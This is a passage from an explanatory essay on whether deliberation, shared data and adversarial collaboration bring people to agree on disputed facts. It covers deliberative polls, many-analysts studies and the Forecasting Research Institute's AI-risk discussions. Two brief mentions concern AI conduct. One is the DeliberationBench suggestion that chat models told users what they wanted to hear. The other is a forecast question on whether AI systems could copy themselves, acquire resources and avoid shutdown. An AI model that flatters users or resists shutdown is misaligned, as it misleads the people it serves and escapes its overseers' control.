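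Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter if the aim is to find out what the public would want after thinking an issue through. That's fair, because a jury's verdict doesn't become worthless when the jurors forget the evidence. But the result still counts against the everyday version of the thesis. The participants went home to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign, and those influences outweighed a weekend of balanced argument.

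### When like-minded people deliberate

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie got nearly the opposite result in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and put them in small groups with others from their own city. The groups discussed affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples, and whether the United States should join a treaty on global warming. Participants gave their opinions privately before and after their group tried to reach a decision.

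On all three issues, the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. People within each group became more alike, while the two cities moved further apart. People's private answers shifted too, so they weren't just going along with the group in public.

Sunstein has two explanations for this kind of group polarization. In a room full of liberals, most of the arguments anyone hears will be liberal ones, and some of them will be new. People also compare themselves with those around them and adjust their views to fit in.

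America in One Room was designed to avoid both problems. Its groups were politically mixed, and the moderators tried to cover the arguments on each side even if nobody in the room raised them. The groups didn't have to reach a decision, so nobody had to give way to reach one. But the two experiments differ in so many ways, including how long people talked, that comparing them can't show which differences mattered.

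Information alone doesn't seem to be enough to change people's minds. Fishkin and colleagues cite two earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all.

Discussion with an AI model has a more mixed effect. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans chatted with one of six models, either about proposals from four earlier deliberative polls or, in the control group, about travel. Across the proposals, people who discussed them tended to shift their views in the same direction as the poll participants had. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed, whereas the polls had narrowed it by an average of 0.31 points on a ten-point scale.

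One reason may be that hearing a political opponent explain a view has an effect that reading the same argument on a screen doesn't. Another possible reason, which Hewitt and colleagues suggest but didn't test, is that the models told users what they wanted to hear. The chats also averaged only about ten minutes, so a weekend with the same model might have had a larger effect.

### Arguments or social pressure?

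If people in a deliberative poll come to hold more similar views, they may have found the same arguments convincing or wanted to get along. *Deliberative Distortions?* tries to distinguish these explanations using 21 deliberative polls, in which 5,736 people deliberated in 372 groups. Counting each group's discussion of each issue separately gives 2,601 cases.

If social pressure changes people's views during deliberation, we would expect group members to become more alike and groups to move towards whichever extreme they already leaned to. We would also expect groups to tend to adopt the views of their male, richer and better-educated members, who often speak more and get more attention.

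Discussion did little to make group members' views more alike, push groups to extremes, or move them towards the views of their more advantaged members. Members' views converged in about 60% of cases, but only slightly. In a group of 20, the average convergence was smaller than if one person at each end had moved a tenth of the scale towards the middle. Groups became more extreme in 45% of cases and less extreme more often than that. They moved towards the views of their more advantaged members slightly less than half the time. The typical participant still moved by about a fifth of the scale, so these results weren't due to people keeping the same views.

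These results are evidence against strong social pressure, but they don't show that arguments caused the changes in opinion. If people had changed their answers at random, groups would also have become more extreme about half the time. Fishkin, who co-wrote the study, invented deliberative polling.

The results are also a problem for the thesis, because if group members hardly became more alike, they hardly converged. This is compatible with America in One Room, since the averages of two parties can move closer while individuals within each party remain spread out. Both findings give much more support to the hope that deliberation will weaken party lines than to the hope that it will make people agree.

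In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) look at whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom. Suppose Ann supports a proposal more than Ben does. If everyone drifts towards the average, Ann will still support it more than Ben, but by less. If they think again about the merits, Ben may end up supporting it more. Goyal and colleagues call this reshuffling "opinion mixing" and measure it with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of people before and after deliberation. It equals 1 if every pair stays in the same order and −1 if every pair swaps.

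Two large online deliberative polls covered rules for virtual worlds in 2022 and AI chatbots in 2023. People's order relative to one another changed more among deliberators than in a control group on 97% of the questions in the first poll and 93% in the second, but the difference was small. On a typical question in the 2022 poll, about 65% of pairs of people in the control group kept their order, compared with 62% of pairs among the deliberators. Most of the reshuffling would therefore have happened without deliberation, presumably because people often answer the same question differently on different days.

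Deliberation didn't reliably bring opinions closer together in these polls either. In the control groups, opinions became slightly less spread out on nearly every question. Among the deliberators, opinions became more spread out on 39% of the questions in 2022 and 9% in 2023.

Reshuffling isn't clear evidence of good reasoning, because conformity could also produce it. If each small group pressed its members towards its own majority view, Ann and Ben could swap places just because she was put in a sceptical group and he in an enthusiastic one. Conformity was weak in the 21 earlier polls, which makes this less likely, but those were different events.

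Goyal and colleagues also examined what people said in a third poll, held with 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions. They used an AI model to rate 6,232 statements on how much each supported the proposal, whether it offered something new and how well the speaker justified it. When a group's discussion was more supportive, its members tended to become more supportive, including those who said nothing about the proposal. The link was stronger in groups that justified their views better, while new ideas made no clear difference.

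This seems to support the view that arguments matter, but a statement earned a high score for justification by including examples or anecdotes. A moving story about one family's medical bills would score well even if the family's case was extremely unusual. People may also have changed their minds while reading the briefings and then spoken accordingly, in which case the discussion didn't persuade them.

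### Why people might reason better together

The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have an explanation for why discussion sometimes helps and sometimes makes things worse. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) and *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people, both to persuade them and to judge whether to believe them. If so, we should expect people to be biased and rather lazy when they look for reasons for their own views, because making the other side's case wouldn't help them persuade anyone. But they should be more demanding when they judge other people's reasons, since accepting a bad argument can harm them.

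In some experiments, most groups have solved a puzzle that only about one person in ten usually solves alone. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to say which cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people pick A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. In a group, someone who notices the 7 can explain it, and the others can see that she's right.

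On this account, bias does little harm in a mixed group and may even help, because each side finds flaws that the other missed, as Alice and Bob did with their ten gun studies. In a group from Boulder, hardly anyone had a reason to look for problems with the liberal arguments, and the members left with more reasons for what they already thought.

But one person can prove the answer to the card puzzle to another in a minute, which isn't possible in a dispute about whether a licensing law reduces homicides. If two people disagree about whether a comparison between states is fair, each may understand the other's argument and still find it weak. Mercier and Sperber's account gives good reason to expect mixed groups to throw out bad arguments, but less reason to expect them to agree once only decent ones are left.

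### Reasoning better without agreeing

People can reason better together and still disagree. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this in 19 deliberative forums. Participants sorted statements about an issue by how much they agreed, then ranked the policy options.

The researchers calculated how similar each pair of participants were in their views on the statements and in their policy rankings. They counted a pair as consistent if the two levels of similarity matched. Two people who disagree about almost every statement are therefore consistent if they want opposite policies, while two people who agree about almost every statement are consistent only if they want the same policy. The researchers combined the results for all pairs into a Deliberative Reason Index, which usually falls between 0 and 1.

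The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. The clearest case is an Australian citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. Before the jury met, its members already agreed on many of the statements, but this agreement barely predicted who wanted to pave the road and who wanted to close it, and the index was −0.07. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this mismatch on misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. By the end, the jurors' preferences fitted their shared views much better, and the index was 0.49. Some of their original disagreement had come from failing to connect their preferences with what they already believed.

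Conformity doesn't easily explain these increases. If people had moved towards the same policy just to please each other, without changing their other views, the index would have tended to fall. In one of the 19 studies, from Sweden, the index stayed about the same in a control group that only answered the questions. Across the forums, the groups that improved most had spent time at the start building trust and agreeing on their own rules for the discussion.

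The index has two drawbacks as a measure of factual agreement. It combines facts and values, so "erosion from the Bloomfield Track is permanently damaging the coral reefs" counts the same as "the fate of the Bloomfield Track is of no concern to me". It also doesn't measure accuracy. If everyone wrongly concluded that the road was harmless and therefore agreed to pave it, the group would score very well.

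### Facts, volunteers and symbols

Most deliberative polls ask people which policies they favour, so they test factual agreement only indirectly. If a Democrat becomes less keen on a $15 minimum wage, her rating doesn't show whether she now expects it to eliminate more jobs or has decided that states should set their own rules. A better test would ask people before and after deliberation how many jobs they think the policy would eliminate, much as Smart and colleagues asked gun experts to estimate effects on deaths. If the estimates converged while the ratings stayed apart, that would support the thesis about facts, even though the ratings alone would suggest that deliberation had failed.

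Participants also choose whether to take part, even when researchers invite a random sample. Compared with the control group, participants in America in One Room were 11 percentage points less likely to have ended their education at or before high school, and they began with somewhat more liberal policy views. Reassuringly, they were no more likely than the control group to think at the start that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons. But the people most convinced that talking to the other side is pointless presumably stayed home, and the thesis is supposed to apply to them too, if they are reasonable.

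The topic may matter even more. Hewitt and colleagues say that deliberative polls depolarize opinion on complex policy questions, as opposed to symbolic issues closely tied to people's identities. A Pacific trade agreement, for example, is central to few people's identities. Party interests can also limit agreement. In a later America in One Room poll on democratic reform, Republicans became more supportive of voting rights for people with felony convictions, and Democrats of paper records and audits of ballots, but the parties stayed far apart on the Electoral College. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, said in Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* that he wasn't surprised, because the parties' interests there obviously diverge.

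Two citizen panels in Oregon followed similar processes, but one came much closer to agreement than the other. Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues studied them in *Participatory Policymaking Across Cultural Cognitive Divides*. Each panel had 24 voters, who spent five days in 2010 on a measure that was about to go to a statewide vote. The researchers also surveyed the panelists' cultural outlook, including whether they leaned towards equality or towards hierarchy. One panel opposed longer mandatory minimum sentences by 21 to 3, and the opponents included people of every outlook. The other backed medical marijuana dispensaries by only 13 to 11. Almost all the support came from people who leaned towards equality, while those who leaned towards hierarchy were mostly opposed.

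Gastil and colleagues think the difference probably lay in the arguments. Supporters of the sentencing measure made a poor case for it, so people with different outlooks could see the same problems. The arguments on marijuana were more evenly matched, which left more room for people's outlooks to decide the matter. Marijuana's symbolism seems a weaker explanation, since prison sentences are symbolic too. Their explanation is plausible, but with only two panels it is still a guess.

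The state sent every registered voter a one-page statement by the sentencing panel, with its main findings and the arguments on both sides. The measure passed anyway, with 57% of the vote.

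## Do experts with the same data reach the same answer?

The Oregon panelists had five days to learn about each measure. Researchers who have studied a question for years come much closer to having all the evidence, and they know how to check each other's work. If they still disagree when they look at the same data, giving everyone else the facts probably won't produce agreement either. The gun-policy experts disagreed, but many of them were advocates, and they had few good studies on most of the laws. A fairer test is to give researchers the same question and the same data.

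### Seventy-one teams and one question

Some economists have argued that immigration weakens public support for the welfare state. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) tested this claim with a many-analysts study, in which independent teams answer one question from the same data.

The data came from a long-running survey that asks people whether the government should be responsible for six things, including health care, housing and jobs. The survey data covered 31 mostly rich countries, and the teams also received figures on immigration to each country. Every team first reproduced a 2014 study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, which had mostly found no effect. Each team then designed the test it thought best and submitted a plan before running it. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed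 a striking result. Most of the researchers were well qualified, and 83% had taught data analysis.

Seventy-one teams with 158 researchers produced numerical results from 1,253 statistical models, no two identical. Just over half of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. A quarter suggested that immigration reduces support for social programmes, and 17% suggested that it increases support.

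The teams' verdicts differed too. Some teams gave separate verdicts for two measures of immigration, which made 89 in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis that immigration reduces support in 54 of these verdicts, accepted it in 23, and said in 12 that the data couldn't test it.

All the teams also joined an online discussion after running their main analyses, and a randomly chosen half had joined one beforehand. Teams could change their models at any point, even after seeing everyone else's results, but none chose to, although some had to fix coding mistakes. This may be because they were already sure of co-authorship and had little reason to redo the work. Still, it doesn't support the idea that experts converge once they compare notes.

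### Which choices drive the spread?

The teams had the same data, so their results must have differed because of what they did with it. Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 common decisions and team characteristics, such as which countries a team included and which statistical method it used. These factors left about 95% of the variation in the estimates unexplained. Research design explained only 2.6%, and the researchers' own characteristics explained at most 1.2%.

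This is probably because the choices matter in combination. As a simple example, suppose a team gets +5 if it measures immigrants as a share of the population and includes the 2016 survey, or if it measures yearly arrivals and leaves 2016 out. Otherwise it gets −5. If the teams divide evenly among the four combinations, the average is zero for each way of measuring immigration, and it is also zero both with and without the 2016 survey. The two choices together then explain all of the spread, though neither explains any of it alone.

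Saltelli, Lachi and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Global Sensitivity Analysis Unveils the Hidden Universe of Uncertainty in Multiverse Studies* by simulating the teams' options, sampling from about 2.7 million possible models. The choice of countries accounted for about 23% of the variation in results, the choice of survey question for 7%, and combinations of choices, mostly of three or more at once, for the remaining 70%. The simulated results were spread about three times as widely as the teams' results, partly because the simulation included combinations that the teams hadn't tried.

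This makes it hard for experts to find the source of a disagreement. Two teams with opposite results would naturally compare their choices one at a time, and each choice might look harmless.

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), the sociologist Per Engzell argues that the results are less alarming than they look. He points out that the teams were testing several hypotheses, since immigration could affect support for public housing without affecting support for pensions. Most of the estimates were close to zero, as they were in the study the teams first reproduced. Much of the variation was among models run by the same team, which a single paper might report.

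In their *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke put the share of variation between teams at only 11.2%. They argue that this was still enough to produce conflicting verdicts, and that readers usually remember a study's verdict. Both points seem right. The experts' numbers disagreed much less than the headline suggests, but readers of different teams' papers could easily have reached opposite conclusions. The teams also interpreted their numbers differently. The share of a team's results that supported its verdict explained only about a third of the variation in verdicts.

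Organisers of many-analysts studies may also pick questions that they expect to produce disagreement. To avoid this, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and a large group of collaborators took a stratified random sample of 100 published studies for *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). They gave one claim from each study, with the original data, to at least five analysts.

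Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Effect sizes agreed less well, with only 34% very close to the original and 57% within a margin four times as wide. Conclusions from experiments held up better than those from observational data, which researchers usually have to rely on when studying disputes about immigration or gun laws. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no more likely to match the original result.

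These figures may somewhat overstate agreement. The analysts had seen the original papers, which could have steered them towards the same answer, and Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose published results they couldn't reproduce. But it seems rare for an expert to conclude the opposite of a published finding. Those who disagree with one usually think the evidence is too weak.

### Do researchers find what they hope to find?

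Before the immigration teams saw any data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed. Breznau and colleagues found no link between these answers and the teams' results. Breznau and the economist George Borjas later found a link when they looked again.

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) classed 31 of the teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and nine as anti-immigration. The average pro-immigration team found that immigration slightly increases support for social programmes, and the average anti-immigration team found that it slightly reduces support. These raw averages were close together. But after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, size, skills and experience, the gap was as large as that between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the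 estimates.

They traced about two thirds of this gap to five choices:

- whether to combine the survey questions into one score
- whether to measure immigrants as a share of the population or by yearly arrivals
- whether to use a method that allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive ones. However, Borjas and Breznau estimated each combination's typical result by averaging the results of the teams that used it. There were 58 combinations and only 71 teams, so some averages may come from a single team, and the two-thirds figure is probably too high.

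They argue that the original study missed the pattern because it compared teams that had made similar choices. If researchers' opinions affect their results by affecting their choices, this comparison hides the effect. It would be like testing whether impatience causes car accidents by comparing only drivers going the same speed.

Other participants had also graded descriptions of the teams' methods without knowing which team had used them or what that team had found. Moderate teams got the best grades on average. That could mean strong opinions lead to worse research, or just that graders prefer conventional methods.

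The researchers' expectations seem to have mattered less than their preferences. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), their expectations about whether immigration would reduce support for social programmes were almost unrelated to whether they wanted more immigration, and didn't predict their results. So if the link between preferences and results is real, differing priors don't explain it, and wishful thinking seems more likely.

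### A dispute about the dispute

The pattern may not be real, though. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but traced the result to what they call a coding error. The error effectively removed 80 data points from four teams whose results went against the ideology hypothesis. Once they corrected it, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

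The problem is the adjustment for academic discipline, which in effect compares teams only with others of a similar background. Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post on the reanalysis, explains that each of the four teams was alone in its category. Their results couldn't affect the estimate because there was no other team in the same category to compare them with. Without the adjustment, there is no clear link between opinions and results.

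Auspurg and Brüderl also objected that Borjas and Breznau had measured the outcome and weighted the teams differently from Breznau's earlier paper. Using the earlier methods made the effect indistinguishable from zero, too.

Borjas and Breznau reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that nothing in the critique warrants a correction. They note that they had already acknowledged the small sample. Auspurg and Brüderl have rechecked more than ten studies and found fault with every one, and in a preprint of the reply dated June 2026, Breznau and Borjas (2026) take this as a sign that the critics may be biased themselves.

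Neither side has conceded. Each had tried many versions of the analysis to show that its answer didn't depend on a few choices. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 models and found a statistically significant effect in 88% of them, by a fairly lenient standard. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and, as Stats and Society reports, found a significant effect in only three. Both pairs used the same 1,253 estimates but disagreed about which models were reasonable enough to include, and trying every reasonable model can't settle that disagreement.

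The critics have the stronger case so far, because an effect that appears only after one adjustment needs a good explanation for why that adjustment reveals it. But their reanalysis doesn't show that researchers are unbiased. The study had only nine anti-immigration teams, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

Immigration may also have been a poor topic for testing whether researchers' views influence their results. A reader's comment on the blog post points out that some libertarians like immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare programmes, so researchers who favour immigration wouldn't all be hoping for the same result.

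### Rivals who write the paper together

Borjas, Breznau and their critics have argued through rival papers, which is how academics usually disagree. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who have published conflicting results agree on a test and then do the study together. Conversable Economist (2023), an economics blog, explains that they have to write a paper all of them can accept, not just print their two positions side by side.

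The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the method, used it in a dispute about money and happiness. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had found that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year, but in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. Their 2023 paper, *Income and emotional well-being: A conflict resolved*, showed that each had been partly right, which neither could tell from his own results. Happiness kept rising with income for most people, but levelled off at around $100,000 for the unhappiest fifth. Kahneman's original questions had been too crude to tell fairly happy people from very happy ones, so he had mostly been measuring unhappiness.

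Gender bias in universities is a harder case. Shulamit Kahn, an economist, had published evidence of inequities facing women in her field. The psychologists Stephen Ceci and Wendy Williams had argued for years that universities mostly treated women fairly. The three reviewed the research from 2000 to 2020 on academics in tenure-track jobs, which are permanent or can become so. *Exploring gender bias in six key domains of academic science* (2023) reports what they came to agree on.

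| Area | Agreed finding |
|---|---|
| Hiring | Women have an advantage |
| Grant funding in the United States | No bias against women |
| Acceptance by journals | No bias against women |
| Recommendation letters | No bias against women |
| Teaching ratings | Bias against women |
| Salary | Bias against women, but less than people often claim |

The work took more than four and a half years, according to a passage from the paper that the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) quotes. Ceci and Williams (2026), in *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy*, recall that both sides began convinced they were right and reluctant to accept evidence against their earlier claims. The two sides kept criticising each other's analyses and running new ones until each had changed some of its positions. All three called it the hardest project of their careers.

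Two people can quote different figures for the pay gap between men and women on university faculties and both be reporting the data correctly. Surveys usually find that the women earn about 18% less than the men. But the men are more likely to be full professors and to work in well-paid fields such as engineering. After accounting for rank, age, field and other differences, the three researchers put the gap at 3.6%.

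It is less clear which figure better measures bias. If universities are slower to promote women because they are women, comparing only professors of the same rank hides part of the bias, just as comparing only teams with similar methods might hide the effect of their opinions. The three researchers didn't present 3.6% as a complete account, and they said broader social factors might still hold women back even in areas where they found no bias. They succeeded partly by narrowing the question to how universities, journals and funders treat men and women at particular points in a career.

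The agreement on teaching ratings is also weaker than the table suggests. Ceci and Williams say that both sides had only modest confidence in the conclusion they shared. In one American experiment, people rated a lecture lower when a woman gave it, but a larger Swedish study didn't find this.

The agreement doesn't seem to have spread very far. Ceci and Williams write that it should have ended the partisan debate but hasn't. The 248 American faculty members they surveyed thought there was more bias in every area than Ceci and Williams believe the evidence shows. In their 2026 article, written without Kahn, they also accuse people with a stake in the issue of deliberately controlling the public's understanding of it. The joint paper was much more cautious in tone, and the accusation probably won't persuade many of the people it describes.

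Still, three people who had publicly disagreed for years eventually endorsed the same six findings. None of the experiments with citizens produced agreement this specific. But people who volunteer to spend years working with their opponents are probably unusually willing to change their minds, and collaborations that collapse may never produce a paper. A list of successful collaborations is therefore weak evidence of how often the method works.

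### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Sometimes a long and polite discussion changes very little. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether artificial intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. Half were worried experts on AI or on risks to humanity. The other half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events.

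They spent eight weeks reading, discussing and looking for the sources of their disagreement. The institute published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

| Median estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The two groups moved only slightly towards each other. After the discussions, Bayes' rule would still require evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't to move someone from the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%. Before the discussions, the figure was about 330 times.

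The institute considered several explanations for the gap. Ignorance seemed unlikely, because the participants had engaged seriously with each other's arguments and the sceptics had heard from experts. The two groups also did not expect very different things to happen before 2030.

The participants tried to find a question that would be answered by 2030 and bring them closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

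The two groups disagreed mostly about the more distant future and about how to judge such questions in general. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and that a claim of extinction needs very strong evidence. The concerned group thought creating something more intelligent than humans was dangerous enough that anyone who thought it safe should bear the burden of proof.

That is close to a difference in priors, and no report on current AI systems is likely to remove it soon. But the groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. The median sceptic put the chance at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. So the sceptics also saw a substantial long-term risk, and much of the disagreement was about how soon and how badly things could go wrong.

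In 2025, the institute checked forecasts from an earlier tournament, held in 2022, in which experts and superforecasters had also argued at length about AI and still disagreed widely. It found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%.

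The more worried group was closer to the truth about the speed of AI progress. But across all the questions that had been answered by then, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the best forecasters were not clearly more or less worried about extinction than the rest. Neither side therefore had a strong reason, based on track records, to defer to the other. AI can also advance quickly without causing a catastrophe, so someone could admit to badly underestimating its progress and still reasonably think extinction very unlikely.

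### What economists agree on

Economists largely agree on some politically disputed questions. The University of Chicago's business school regularly polls a panel of prominent American economists of differing political views. In 2012, about 80% of them disagreed that rent control had improved the amount and quality of affordable housing in cities such as New York, and almost none agreed. About 80% also thought that President Obama's 2009 stimulus, which many Republican politicians were then calling a failure, had lowered unemployment by the end of 2010.

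The panel agreed less on other questions. Fewer than half thought the benefits of the stimulus would exceed its costs, a harder question that depends partly on how one values jobs now against debt later. In 2013 the panel split almost evenly on whether raising the federal minimum wage to $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

In *Views among Economists* (2013), Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl examined whether economists agree because they have seen the same evidence or because they already think alike. The panel of economists they studied agreed more on questions with a large body of research. If the economists merely shared an outlook, they might have agreed just as much on questions that nobody had studied well. Gordon and Dahl also found no sign that the panel divided into liberal and conservative camps. Both results suggest that the evidence explains much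 of the agreement.

But the panelists came from a handful of elite universities and had similar training, so they could share assumptions that comparing their answers would not reveal. Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang tested whether economists' agreement with a statement depends on its source, in an experiment with 2,425 economists in 19 countries. They showed participants statements by well-known economists and randomly varied the name attached. Participants agreed less with the same statement when it was attributed to someone outside the mainstream or had no name attached. Most had said only the content of a statement should matter.

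An author's reputation for careful work is some evidence that a claim is true. But when economists rely on reputation, some of the agreement in these polls may come from trusting the same people. An outsider should then treat 40 economists who agree as fewer than 40 independent opinions, though still as a good deal more than one.

Ordinary Americans don't seem to find the economists' agreement very persuasive. Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales asked a sample of the public some of the panel's questions for *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (2013). The share of economists who agreed with a statement differed from the public's share by 35 percentage points on average, and the gap was widest where economists agreed most with each other. More than nine in ten economists thought a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-efficiency rules for cars, but fewer than one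 in four members of the public did. Telling people what the economists thought made little difference to their answers.

Sapienza and Zingales suspect that people doubted the assumptions behind the economists' answers. An economist who calls a carbon tax cheap may be assuming that the government will return the revenue to taxpayers or spend it sensibly. Someone who expects the government to waste the money could understand the economics and still disagree.

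## How does loyalty to a political group block agreement on facts?

People may have good reasons to doubt an economist's assumptions about a carbon tax, but they may also reject a fact because accepting it would put them at odds with their friends. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and the psychologists he works with call this identity-protective cognition. It is a kind of motivated reasoning, in which people reason toward the conclusion they want, in this case to keep their standing in a group or their loyalty to it. If it is common, people could fully understand the same information and still disagree.

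### The price of being wrong

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, compare how two kinds of mistake affect the person who makes them. Suppose a woman in a conservative town forms a false belief about climate change. Her driving and her vote are too small to affect the climate or the law, so the mistake does her almost no harm. But if she adopts a belief that her neighbours associate with the other side, she may lose their trust and some of her customers. It can therefore make sense for her to read the evidence in a way that keeps her in agreement with them. When everyone does this, the country is slower to agree on facts that it needs to get right.

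Kahan and colleagues think political loyalty blocks agreement on very few facts. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, for example. People start to divide when a position becomes a sign of membership in a group.

The economist Bryan Caplan makes a similar argument about the consequences of being wrong in Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006). Someone who underestimates the dangers of heavy drinking can ruin his life, but if he underestimates the benefits of immigration, his life will probably go on as before. Because false political beliefs do so little harm to the person who holds them, people indulge in the ones that feel good, such as blaming foreigners for economic problems. Caplan calls this "rational irrationality" and compares it to pollution, because one person's contribution hardly matters but millions together do real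 damage. He thinks it can explain, as mere ignorance can't, why people who have barely looked into a subject are so sure of themselves and get angry when someone contradicts them.

For Caplan, the reward for holding a mistaken belief is emotional comfort, which people can enjoy without belonging to a group. Many of his examples are mistakes that much of the public shares. In one survey, 47% of non-economists said that "too many immigrants" was a major reason the economy wasn't doing better, while 80% of economists said it wasn't a reason at all. Adjusting for party and ideology made the overall gap between the public's economic beliefs and the economists' slightly larger. People can therefore agree on something false when being wrong does them little harm individually. Such mistakes divide people by party only when the parties' supporters find different beliefs comforting, or expect different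 beliefs of each other.

Caplan's view that voters mostly support what they think is best for society weakens the argument about prices. Suppose a bad law would cost each of 300 million people $1,000, and one woman's vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding whether it passes. Her own expected loss is a hundredth of a cent, but the expected loss to everyone is $30,000. If she cared about strangers even a hundredth as much as she cares about herself, getting the facts right would be worth $300 to her. Caplan could reply that nobody feels a loss of that kind, while people immediately feel the pleasure of a flattering belief or the sting of a friend's disapproval. That is plausible, but it is a claim about psychology that we can't settle with arithmetic.

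The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the same behaviour by evolution. In *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), he argues that our ancestors could die for being on the wrong side of a political argument. He thinks this is why people still treat arguments as soldiers, and why conceding a good point to the other side feels like betraying their own side. He gives no evidence for this history, though the behaviour he describes is familiar. His advice, which is easier to test, is to avoid political examples when the subject doesn't require them. He complains, for instance, about a standard logic puzzle that asks whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist.

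### Loyalty, anger, moral conviction and distrust

Partisans are often angry with their opponents, convinced that their own side is morally right, and distrustful of what the other side says. Any of these could lead them to disagree about facts, even if they had no wish to stay in good standing with their group.

The evidence that anger causes factual mistakes is thin. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* presents a mathematical model in which people like to match their own party's choices and to differ from the other party's. If matching matters more to them, the parties are about the same size, and people see both parties equally, everyone ends up making the same choice. Showing them mostly the other party's choices can split them. This suggests that more contact between people who dislike each other could backfire, but the model is about choices in general and doesn't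 include factual errors.

Some of what Kahan and colleagues attribute to group loyalty could come from people's moral values. In the gun experiment described below, they measured loyalty by asking about party and ideology, but in earlier studies they had sorted people by moral outlook, such as whether they favour equality or hierarchy. They report that polarization in the gun experiment looks even stronger when they sort people by outlook, although people with strong outlooks of this kind are often not very partisan. Values and loyalty are hard to separate because people tend to choose friends who share their values.

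Distrust can divide people even when they only want the truth. In *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024), simulated people who cared only about accuracy still polarized, partly because of how they judged their sources. Their social network made the polarization worse, especially when the network was large.

People who judge a source by whether its claims seem likely could come to trust different sources, even if they aren't trying to please their friends. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that a gun law works and Bob is 20% sure. Both think a new source is equally likely to be reliable, meaning right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin toss. The source says the law doesn't work. By Bayes' rule, Alice should now think there is a 34% chance that the source is reliable, while Bob should think there is a 60% chance. They will then give different weight to whatever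 it says next.

To isolate loyalty, then, an experiment has to change the reminder of people's groups and keep the evidence and its source the same.

### A graph of Arctic sea ice

The sociologist Damon Centola and his colleagues Douglas Guilbeault and Joshua Becker came close to doing this in *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends* (2018). They recruited 2,400 Americans online, half of them liberal and half conservative, showed them a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice, and asked them to forecast the amount of ice in 2025. The graph is easy to misread because its last point goes up although the overall trend goes down, as the researchers explain in Inverse's *Misinterpretation of Climate Data Comes Down to Political Loyalty*. They counted a forecast as right if it was lower than the last point.

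Each person answered once alone and then had two chances to revise. In the control groups, people revised without any new information. In the networks, which each had 20 liberals and 20 conservatives, everyone saw the average answer of the four people they were connected to. In some networks, people saw only this average, while in others they also saw either the logos of the Democratic and Republican parties at the bottom of the screen or the political ideology of each of the four people.

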